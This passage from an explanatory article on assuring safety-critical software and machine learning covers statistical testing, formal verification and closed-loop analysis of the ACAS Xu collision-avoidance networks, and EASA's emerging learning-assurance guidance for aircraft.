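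Starting every test in the same state can also miss faults that build up slowly, such as memory filling up. A real demand may come after the system has been running for months, but these faults may never appear in five minutes. ONR partly covers this with long trials on site, giving 12 months as an example for the most critical reactor systems before the reactor starts up.

Testers also have to check whether the system responded correctly in each of thousands of tests, which in practice requires a second program to calculate the right answers. If that program misses half the failures, 4,603 tests with no detected failures support only a claim that the probability of failure is below 1 in 500.

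### Are the legs independent?

Two legs are most useful when they miss different faults. Suppose each leg misses 10 per cent of serious faults. If they miss them independently, only 1 per cent get past both. But if half of the faults each leg misses come from a mistake in the requirements that both legs rely on, about 5 per cent of serious faults get past both.

The requirements are the most likely shared weakness, as they were on Ariane 5. Using different people and tools, as ONR requires, does little to protect against errors in a shared specification, though ONR also asks the independent team to check whether the specification is adequate. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues listed the dependence between arguments, and how to combine them, among the open research questions.

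### Where does the prior come from?

The 90 per cent figure in the example was invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the reviews justify only a 10 per cent chance of no faults, the worst-case failure rate after 4,600 clean tests rises from 1 in 117,000 demands to about 1 in 4,200.

Nobody has a good way to measure this probability. Estimating it from faults in earlier projects would require similar programs and a way to tell which ones had no faults. Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that any software development standard produces a predictable level of reliability. They advise readers to assume that even fairly small programs contain design faults, so 90 per cent seems optimistic for 100,000 lines of code.

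Engineers can avoid part of this difficulty by requiring the program to be free of faults that would cause failure more often than, say, once in a million demands, rather than perfect. This barely changes the arithmetic and makes the prior easier to believe. The prior is still a judgement, however, and two competent engineers could reasonably disagree about it by a wide margin. That is a good reason to rely on the software for less than the evidence seems to support, as Sizewell B did.

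The prior is even harder to justify for a learned system. The test formula also applies to a neural network, since it depends only on whether each demand succeeds. But much of the design evidence at Sizewell B came from people reading code and comparing it with a specification, and a network's weights cannot be read that way. In 1998 the study group advised against neural networks in systems that need high integrity, because their behaviour can be unpredictable and hard to validate. Engineers then had few ways of proving anything about what a trained network would do.

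## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Since 1998, researchers have developed several ways to prove properties of trained neural networks. They often test these methods on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. The networks described here are research prototypes, whereas the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, stores its decisions in large tables.

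### A table computed from a model

ACAS Xu chooses among five pieces of advice about once a second: "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice.

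Nobody wrote rules for this choice. The designers built a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each situation that could follow from the present one under each piece of advice. Collisions have a high cost in such a model, and disruptive alerts a lower one. A method called dynamic programming then calculates a score for giving advice a in situation s:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′).

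Here c is the immediate cost, p is the probability of moving to situation s′, and the minimum assumes that the system gives the best advice from then on. The best advice has the lowest score, though some papers reverse the sign and pick the highest. If real aircraft move differently from the modelled ones, the advice may be wrong.

The computer can do this only for a finite grid of situations, and the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a version reduced by a factor of 180. It still has 120 million grid points with five scores each, and needs more than 2 gigabytes. Older aircraft computers could hold perhaps 120 megabytes. Modern hardware has ample memory, but certifying it for aircraft is slow and expensive.

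### Forty-five small networks

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues had explored replacing the table with a neural network trained to reproduce its scores. In the later work, Julian and colleagues' network needed only 2.4 megabytes. The best alternative they tried, a decision tree, gave different advice from the table in more than 6 per cent of situations, even at 100 megabytes.

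A network can match the table's scores closely and still give different advice, because the two best pieces of advice often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can swap them. The researchers therefore added a penalty for errors that made the best advice look worse or the other advice look better. With this penalty, the network reproduced 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turns, compared with 72 to 74 per cent without it.

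The collision avoidance system splits the work among 45 networks to speed up each decision. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until vertical separation is lost, which has nine. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden nodes.

This learned system is unusually easy to check because the table gives a right answer at every grid point, whereas the blade inspector in the earlier example has no complete list of right answers. But the network also produces answers between grid points, where the table has no entries to compare them with.

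### How Reluplex searches for a mistake

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that could prove properties of these networks for whole ranges of inputs. One property is that the advice must not be "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the drone. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder is flying at 960 feet per second or more.

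Reluplex searches that range for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it rules out every possibility, the property holds.

The difficulty comes from the hidden nodes. Each computes x, the weighted sum of its inputs, and outputs max(0, x), so a positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. If we knew which nodes were on, meaning that their sums were positive, only linear equations and inequalities would remain, which the long-established *simplex* method can solve. But 300 nodes can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

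Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by letting values temporarily violate the max(0, x) rule and correcting them as it searches. For example, a small network might have one input x and two hidden nodes, which calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x), with their sum as the output. Reluplex can check whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5.

1. The program starts with every value at 0. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
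2. One hidden node must now supply that 0.5, so the program sets the first node's output to 0.5.
3. That node's own input is still 0, which breaks the max(0, x) rule. The program raises it to 0.5, and x must then be 0.5 too.
4. The second node now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, as it should. The program has found a valid answer, x = 0.5, without having to consider the on and off cases separately.

On the real networks, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases only after it has repaired the same node five times. It also tracks the range of values each node can take, because a node whose sum cannot be negative needs no splitting. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes often settled all the others.

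### Ten properties

The team checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one.

| Situation | Required result | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advice | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead, approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
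| 4. Slower intruder close ahead, flying the same way | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right turn | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
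| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left turn | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 without an answer. Checking the sixth property on a single network took 50 hours.

The two properties that failed did so for different reasons. Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 violations of the second property were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The requirement was therefore wrong, or at least stricter than necessary. The violation of the eighth property was a real error, because the network's output differed from the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

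### From single decisions to whole encounters

A proof about one decision doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other. In the third property, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so even from 1,800 feet apart they would meet in less than a second. A turn in either direction would satisfy the property, but it would come too late to help.

To find out whether the advice prevents collisions, researchers have to analyse the networks together with the moving aircraft. This is called *closed-loop* verification. Bak and Tran (2022) attempted it for the full range of speeds and headings in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows the advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A safe system should at least prevent collisions under these conditions.

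They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They defined a near collision as the two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, and divided all such states into 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states, and kept only the states in which the advice led to the collision.
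4. They repeated this second by second. If they reached a state in which the aircraft were still outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet, they had found a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

A range of positions contains infinitely many inputs, so Bak and Tran rounded each state to a grid before giving it to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to try. When they found a path, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

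The search usually found a real near collision in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was slow and the intruder fast, and even turning as soon as the intruder came into range did not prevent the near collision. This might be a limit of the system's range more than a mistake in the networks. A second case is harder to excuse, because the drone was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it and the system turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left to a strong right a few seconds before the near collision. The switch came just as the intruder's relative angle jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but far apart as inputs to a network.

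This doesn't contradict the Reluplex proofs, which cover different properties. Bak and Tran analysed the networks but not the original table, so their result doesn't show how much of the danger came from compressing the table into networks.

Researchers proved the system safe for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the version of the system that rounds its inputs. Those speeds, about 590 to 710 knots, are faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the result is of little use for most drones. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, the researchers found another near collision.

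Random simulation is much worse at finding such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. Each batch found an average of about 17 near collisions when the aircraft were at the same height, but only 0.07 when they were closing vertically, so more than nine batches in ten probably found none of the vertical cases. The fastest drone in those vertical cases flew at 343 feet per second.

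### Proofs and rounding errors

Most of these proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the computer doesn't keep enough digits. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before the addition gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs if they add the numbers in a different order.

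Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate a proof. They studied image classifiers, not collision-avoidance networks, and the property was robustness, meaning that altering an image by less than a set amount should not change its label. They reduced each image's brightness until the tool MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. They then looked for the altered image that came closest to changing the label, and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors caused the network to label it differently.

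The researchers tried 32 images from each of two collections on five ways of running the network, 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found an image that the proof had ruled out, so the proof did not hold. They had deliberately chosen images at the limit of what the tool could prove, so this is not the failure rate of ordinary proofs.

Reluplex has the same weakness. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored the equations if it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct answers. Jia and Rinard report that other researchers have seen both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give wrong results on large benchmarks.

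Jia and Rinard argue that proving a slightly stricter property leaves a safe margin only if someone has also established how large the rounding errors can get. That depends on the exact program and hardware that run the network, so moving it to an aircraft's computer can mean establishing the limit again. Another option is to restrict the network's values to coarse steps so that rounding can remove the errors completely, but researchers know less about training such networks.

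### What verification tools can do now

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) sets 186 checks based on the ten original properties and allows 116 seconds for each, because the whole benchmark is capped at six hours. Such a limit would have made little sense in 2017, when the original checks took anywhere from seconds to days and some never finished. The limit doesn't show how many checks the tools completed.

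According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also supports image-processing networks and transformers, the design behind large language models. Like Reluplex, it calculates ranges for the nodes and splits the problem where those ranges are too wide, but it does much of this work on graphics processors.

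The organisers have also had to deal with rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both answers counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overrule a proof only if a fixed reference program confirms it with no tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that the reference program also rounds its results, so the new rule makes the judgement repeatable but does not solve the rounding problem.

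Closed-loop verification has advanced less. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two kinds of method. One analyses the network and the aircraft's motion together, but must use tools not built for networks. The other analyses them separately, which works better for large networks but makes the results harder to combine.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that a property is violated and tests this method on the ACAS Xu networks. These bounds are useful when a property fails for some inputs but the failures may be very rare. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) stores the table as a compact diagram of yes-or-no choices instead of a neural network. A computer can check properties of the diagram exactly, including properties that relate several quantities, such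 as those about an intruder that is behind the drone and slower than it.

### Simulated encounters and a flight test

The ACAS X systems themselves have relied heavily on simulation. Their designers built statistical models of how aircraft behave in real encounters, and earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. The main measure compares the number of near collisions with and without the system.

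This measures how much the system reduces risk in realistic traffic with imperfect sensors, which the proofs do not establish. Julian and colleagues assessed their network in the same way. Over millions of encounters, it did better than the table on most measures and slightly worse on one operational measure. They attribute the improvement to the network's smooth output, which removes artefacts of the table's grid.

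However, an average can hide individual failures, such as the drone that turned back into an intruder's path, because a system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one still scores well. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) also stresses that simulations cannot guarantee a network's behaviour because they cover only a finite number of encounters.

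A directed search can find rare failures more efficiently than random sampling. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues use a learning algorithm to steer a simulator towards the most likely sequence of events that ends in a chosen failure. The method requires little knowledge of the system's inner workings, but finding no failure does not prove the system is safe.

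NASA's uncrewed Ikhana aircraft carried ACAS Xu in a successful flight test in 2014. A flight test can include only a few encounters, so it provides little evidence about rare collisions. It is valuable because it uses real sensors and a real aircraft, whereas Bak and Tran had to assume that both were perfect.

The standards for ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, followed in 2018, and those for ACAS Xu in 2020. None of this test evidence automatically applies to a network that replaces the table, because the network sometimes gives different advice.

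### A table for the network's mistakes

A *safety net* deals with those differences. Engineers train a network to imitate the table, run it on every grid point, and store the correct advice in a smaller table wherever the network gets it wrong. In use, the system checks the smaller table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

Other researchers had already introduced the idea for part of ACAS Xu. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) published the first reproducible version in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They tried it on two simplified open-source systems, HCAS, which gives advice on turning, and VCAS, which gives advice on climbing and descending.

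| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of table of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |

Each decision takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on the workstation, far below the one second available. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data. This would normally be a serious mistake, but it is reasonable here because the data contains every grid point and the networks only have to memorise them.

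Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the roughly 4 gigabytes of memory that the much larger ACAS Xu table would take. A fairer comparison is with a plain table for the same simplified systems. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points, so storing one byte of advice for each would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For VCAS, a plain table would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the safety net. The researchers estimate that more compact storage could reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, so the method may still save space there. They also say that the full ACAS X systems have far more grid points, and that the sizes they report are not estimates for a real product.

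The final design also loses information that ACAS Xu uses, because the design's networks learn only which advice is best, not the five scores. Julian and colleagues wanted to keep the scores because ACAS Xu averages them over several possible positions when sensor readings are uncertain, and can combine them when there is more than one intruder.

The safety net guarantees that its advice matches the table at every grid point. Between grid points, it rounds the situation to the nearest one. The earlier version proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the vertical time. Neither version corrects mistakes in the table, so if the table's advice leads to a collision, the safety net will give the same advice. Finding out whether it does would still require a closed-loop analysis. The rounding should make that analysis easier, since Bak and Tran's method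 works on systems that round their inputs to a grid.

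## Europe's assurance process for machine learning in aircraft

Most learned systems have no table like ACAS Xu's to check their answers against. A camera system that finds the runway will process images that nobody has labelled, so engineers need some other reason to trust its answers. EASA, the European regulator, has worked on this problem since 2019 with companies that want to put neural networks in aircraft.

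### Where the older process breaks down

DO-178C relies on tracing requirements to lines of code, but nobody can trace them to a neural network's weights. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing a new standard for machine learning, contrasts software that people design for other people to read with designs produced by a machine. Engineers can still check the code that multiplies a network's inputs by its weights, but that code is the same whether the network has learned to find cracks or runways.

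Code coverage doesn't help either. In the blade inspector, for example, the program might calculate a weighted sum for each node and replace it with zero if it is negative, which is one decision with one condition. Processing a single photograph runs this code once for every node, perhaps a million times, and some of the sums will be negative and others not. One photograph can therefore execute every statement, produce both outcomes of the decision and achieve the MC/DC coverage required at level A, even if the weights are random numbers.

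EASA calls its process *learning assurance* and defines it as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that a developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough and be robust. Written requirements still govern the system as a whole. Below that level, most of the design evidence concerns the data and the training. Reviewers can't read the weights, so more of the case depends on tests.

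### From a V to a W

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight software, drew up the process in a joint project that ended in March 2020, using a network that guides landings by camera as their example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a second project, which used a system for spotting other aircraft and looked more closely at how to move a network onto an aircraft's computer. EASA developed the results into numbered objectives, most recently in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024).

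The process is shaped like a W because the team must build and check two models. The *trained model* is the network on the developers' machines after training, and the *inference model* is the version that runs on the aircraft. The team works down from the requirements through the data to training, comes up to verify the trained model, goes down again to implement it, and comes back up through checks on the implemented version to the original requirements. The rest of the system follows an ordinary V-shaped process in parallel.

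### Requirements and the operational design domain

The team first writes requirements for the learned component, including those for safety, performance and interfaces. It also describes the operational design domain by choosing parameters, such as image brightness, and setting their ranges (Objective DA-03).

The component's domain can be narrower than the whole system's. An aircraft may fly in fog even though its camera network is trusted only in clear air, so something else has to guide it in fog. Occasionally the component's domain is wider, because training on conditions beyond the system's limits can improve performance within them. The range for one condition can also depend on another condition, so listing a separate minimum and maximum for each may not be enough.

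Objective DA-04 adds data requirements that cover matters such as where the data comes from, how accurate it must be, who labels it and how separate the training and test data must be. These requirements serve some of the purposes that low-level requirements serve in ordinary software.

Specialists in both the aircraft system and machine learning then review whether the parameters and ranges are correct and complete (DA-07). Like the reviews of Ariane 5, this check depends on somebody noticing what is missing.

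Engineers may have to revisit the requirements in later steps. For example, they might shrink each photograph to make the network faster, which could make the smallest cracks disappear. That choice creates a derived requirement about image size, and DA-08 requires the team to report it to the people doing the safety assessment. They may reject the smaller image.

### Data management

The team collects the data, labels it, cleans it and divides it into three sets (DM-06). The *training set* is for adjusting the weights and the *validation set* for comparing different versions of the network. The *test set* is for checking the finished network. (Validation has a different meaning here from checking that requirements are right.)

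EASA wants the data to be complete and representative. Complete data includes every kind of condition in the operational design domain, while representative data includes them in the right proportions. These aims can conflict. If oil covers the lens in 1 photograph in 10,000, a representative set of 100,000 contains about ten such photographs, which is probably too few for training or testing.

One way to check completeness is to divide the range of each parameter into intervals and count the examples in every combination. With eight parameters and ten intervals each, there are 100 million combinations, so most will be empty in any dataset of practical size. Some properties are difficult to describe with parameters. EASA cites the backgrounds in images, which nobody could list completely.

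EASA commissioned a study of these methods from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on two years of work with three examples: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and ACAS Xu. None of the tools the consortium tried measured completeness or representativeness directly. It calls the information they provide "fuzzy" and says experts still have to interpret it.

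For safety-related applications, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets. Read literally, this would allow two photographs of the same blade, taken a second apart, to go into different sets. The network could then score well by memorizing the blade, so a sensible team would keep all the photographs from one engine in the same set.

The team checks the data against its requirements after each operation, because cleaning can introduce errors. For example, someone might delete a strange-looking photograph because they think it is faulty, when it shows a rare kind of damage. If the checks reveal a gap, the team has to collect more data, alter existing images or generate artificial ones.

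### Training

Before training, the team describes the network's architecture (LM-01) and records details of the training, such as the algorithm, the method for setting initial weights and the expected performance (LM-02). EASA also requires the team to confirm that the network will not keep learning in service, because EASA's guidance doesn't cover systems that change after approval.

Training produces a set of weights and a record of how the errors fell (LM-05). The team measures the model's performance on the validation set. If performance is too low, the team changes the settings or even the type of model and trains again, as many times as necessary.

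This choice involves a trade-off between *bias* and *variance* (LM-07). Bias is the systematic error a model makes because it is too simple, and more data does not remove it. A model that is too flexible has high variance, meaning it can change considerably when part of its training data is replaced. EASA accepts a simpler model with somewhat more bias if it still meets the performance requirements, because such a model may generalise better and be easier to explain.

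The team must also analyse how stable the training process is (LM-11). It might replace some photographs, change a few labels or start from different random weights, and see whether training still produces a similar network. If it doesn't, the good result may have been partly due to chance.

### Checking the trained model

The team now runs the trained model on the test set for the first time (LM-09) and tests it against the requirements (LM-10). They check that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't change the model's answers too much anywhere in the operational design domain (LM-12). They also test it under adverse conditions, including snow or fog, inputs from outside the domain, and images designed to fool the network (LM-13).

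EASA considers formal methods promising for this last check but limited to local results. A proof might show that no slight change in brightness alters the model's answer for one photograph, but every other photograph would need its own proof. The consortium reached a similar conclusion and recommended combining proofs with statistical tests, which can sample much more of the domain but guarantee less about any one point.

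If the network performs poorly in testing, the team goes back to the data or the training settings. EASA warns that doing so may invalidate the test set. Once engineers have seen which test photographs the network gets wrong, they can correct those particular mistakes, and the next score will reflect those corrections rather than its performance on new photographs. The team may therefore need a new, independent test set.

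Even choosing among finished networks can have this effect. Suppose 20 networks each have a true error rate of 5 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. On 1,000 test photographs, the best of the 20 will typically appear to have an error rate of about 3.7 per cent, by chance. Networks trained on the same data tend to share mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller. Cima and colleagues still warn that such comparisons can undermine any guarantee based on the test set, and advise developers to control them carefully.

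### Moving the model to the aircraft

Implementation turns the trained model into a program that fits the aircraft's computer. Engineers freeze the weights, remove the parts needed only for training and convert the model to a different file format. They may also change how the computer represents numbers. At this stage, EASA allows only changes that preserve the network's behaviour and performance within agreed tolerances. The team has to return to the training stage to assess and verify any change that does affect them, such as deleting nodes to save memory (LM-06).

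The program itself follows the usual software standards, because by this point it is ordinary code with a large set of fixed numbers. For the hardware, however, EASA says its existing guidance doesn't cover the peculiarities of graphics processors, whose timing can be hard to predict, and that these processors need separate guidance.

The team then checks that the conversion "has not adversely altered the defined model properties" (IMP-06) and runs the same test set on the inference model (IMP-08). The team has to explain any difference, and the result goes to the safety assessment.

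Comparing the two models' overall scores is a weak check on the conversion. If the trained model labels 9,700 of 10,000 photographs correctly and the inference model labels 9,690 correctly, the conversion might have introduced ten mistakes, or it might have introduced 110 and corrected 100 others. Comparing the answers photograph by photograph would show which happened. If the engineers had proved a property of the trained model, they would also need to show that the property still holds with the new computer's rounding, the difficulty that Jia and Rinard exploited.

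Finally, the team tests the component on the real computer, then with the sensors and other equipment connected. The Ariane 5 project left out this kind of test and used software models in place of the real inertial units.

### Independent checks and the return to requirements

EASA next asks for "verification of verification", a check that the earlier checks were adequate. The team reassesses the operational design domain and confirms that the test set covers it (DM-08). It also reviews the test procedures, the results and the explanations for any discrepancies (LM-16 and IMP-12). The team can begin this work early but can finish it only after verifying the inference model on the aircraft's computer.

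Measuring how much of the domain the tests reached is the nearest equivalent to code coverage, which measures how much of the program they ran. EASA suggests, among other measures, covering every combination of values for each pair of parameters in the domain. With eight parameters and ten intervals each, there are 28 pairs and 2,800 such combinations, compared with 100 million combinations of all eight parameters. Each photograph covers 28 of the 2,800, so a few hundred well-chosen photographs could be enough.

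Testing every pair of conditions has the same weakness as MC/DC. If the network fails only when the lens is oily, the light is dim and the engine is of one particular type, the tests might never combine all three.

In the last step, the team verifies every requirement for the component with the whole system assembled (DA-10), using established methods for aircraft systems. After a failure, the team may have to return to almost any earlier step, because the cause could be the program, the training, a gap in the data or a mistake in the requirement.

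EASA expects some teams to be unable to meet every objective on learning assurance or explainability. Those teams must decide whether the system needs extra protection (SRM-01), such as a runtime monitor that switches to a conventional backup. EASA does not allow this protection to make up for gaps in the safety assessment. Once the system is in service, the organisation records data and checks for declining performance, which could occur if, for example, a new camera produces slightly different images.

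### How well will it do on new inputs?

Under Objective LM-04, "the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." A *generalisation bound* is a limit on how much worse a model may perform in service than in development. Under LM-14, the applicant then checks the predicted bound against the test set.

The example in EASA's Concept Paper uses a measure of flexibility called the *VC dimension*, after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of examples for which a type of model can reproduce every possible set of labels. Suppose the blade inspector labeled a blade damaged if its crack was longer than a single adjustable threshold. The threshold could be set to give a single blade either label. But for two blades with cracks of different lengths, no threshold could label the one with the shorter crack damaged and the other sound, so the VC dimension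 is 1.

If E_in is the error rate on N training examples, E_out the error rate in service and d the VC dimension, then with probability at least 1 − δ

|E_out − E_in| < √{[d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N}.

A larger d weakens the bound because a very flexible model can fit its training data by memorising it, so a good training score means less. More data strengthens it. The table sets δ to 1 per cent. (Other versions of the bound have different constants, which change the figures but not the pattern.)

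| VC dimension | Training examples | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 55 |
| 100,000 | 650 million | 3.8 |

The bound is useful for the rule with one adjustable number. If that rule mislabels 2 per cent of the training blades, it should mislabel fewer than 6 per cent in service. For the model in the third row, the same training score allows an error rate of up to 57 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. A VC dimension of 100,000 is modest for a network that processes images, because VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights. Reducing this model's margin between training error and the bound to 3.8 points would take about 650 million labelled photographs.

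EASA acknowledges this problem. It says that for large models the bounds are often too large "without an unreasonable amount of training data", and suggests a bound calculated from the test set instead. If E_test is the error rate on M test examples, a standard version is

E_out < E_test + √[ln(1/δ) / 2M].

With 10,000 test photographs and δ again at 1 per cent, the last term is 1.5 percentage points. If the network mislabels 3 per cent of them, its error rate in service should be below 4.5 per cent. This holds for a network of any size, but only if the photographs are a random sample of those it will process in service and the team has not used them to choose or adjust the network.

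This is closely related to the calculation for Sizewell B. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 photographs, the same 4.6/p rule supports a claim of fewer than about 1 error in 2,170. LM-04 appears to require design evidence, obtained from the type of model and the amount of training data before anyone tests the result. But for large networks, engineers currently have to meet it mainly with test evidence.

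### What the MLEAP study found

The MLEAP Consortium tried several kinds of bound, first on small examples and then on its three aviation tasks. For moderately sized networks, some methods gave precise bounds, which adds confidence that performance on the test set will persist. For deep networks, the bounds were inconclusive. On some measures that researchers had proposed for predicting generalisation, networks with better values generalised worse.

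The first result is encouraging for simple functions with a few numerical inputs. The second affects many of the applications that make machine learning attractive, such as speech and image recognition, because these usually need deep networks.

The consortium recommends supplementing the bounds with other evidence, including statistical tests, simulation of different scenarios and a careful study of the errors. It also suggests *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible answers chosen to include the right one a stated proportion of the time.

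Studying the errors matters because all these bounds concern averages. Suppose oil on the lens affects 2 per cent of the test photographs and the network gets every one of them wrong. It could still be right on 97 per cent of the whole test set. At an airline where oil affects 20 per cent of photographs, the same network would be wrong on about 21 per cent. The bound would have been calculated correctly, but its assumption about the photographs would no longer hold.

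An error rate of a few per cent is also far above the rates usually required in aviation. Engineers can reduce it by combining several images, but glare that hides a crack in one image may well hide it in the next two. As with Sizewell B's two protection systems, the benefit depends on how independent the failures are.

### The state of the rules

None of EASA's objectives is binding yet. The Concept Paper is meant to show applicants what EASA is likely to expect, and EASA can refer to it when agreeing the terms of a particular project. EASA also concedes that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives. Several other documents are in preparation.

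| Document | Status in October 2026 | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in 2024 as guidance | Supervised learning, with first objectives for unsupervised learning |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation |
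| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Supervised learning, up to assurance level C |

In *supervised learning*, people supply the right answer for each training example, as the inspectors did for the blades. In *unsupervised learning*, the algorithm looks for patterns in data without these answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the system learns from rewards by trial and error.

Proposed Issue 03 is the last Concept Paper in EASA's current plan (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be elsewhere or absent altogether. Issue 02 covered only systems that assist people or work under their oversight.

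The proposed amendment is the step towards actual rules. EASA wrote it in response to the requirements of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. It would support AI in the areas of aviation that the Act identifies and create a framework that EASA could later extend to other areas.

EUROCAE and the American body SAE International have been writing the industry standard through a joint committee since 2019, so it has two numbers, ED-324/ARP6983. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments on the draft until mid-September. At that time the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026.

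It missed that date. The page for EUROCAE's AI working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft in October 2026, with a new target of 31 December. Worked examples of how to use it, and an analysis of reinforcement learning, are due in mid-2027.

The first edition will cover only *offline* learning, in which training ends before the system enters service. It excludes information security and human factors, on which the committee has begun separate work. It also goes no higher than level C, which excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA has set the same initial limit for supervised learning and allows unsupervised learning only at level D. These limits exclude the jet engine's overspeed protection, which is at level A.

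These limits are sensible while experience is scarce, since they restrict the harm a mistake can do. But they depend on assessors judging the effects of failure correctly. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which corresponds to level C. If assessors made the same mistake about a learned function, the limits would still permit its use.

SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at agreed thresholds. This works for a component, where a missed crack is a measurable error, but less well for the whole system, because MCAS met its requirements and was still dangerous. The draft partly addresses this problem by keeping the hazard assessment and the existing aircraft-level standards.

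### The American route

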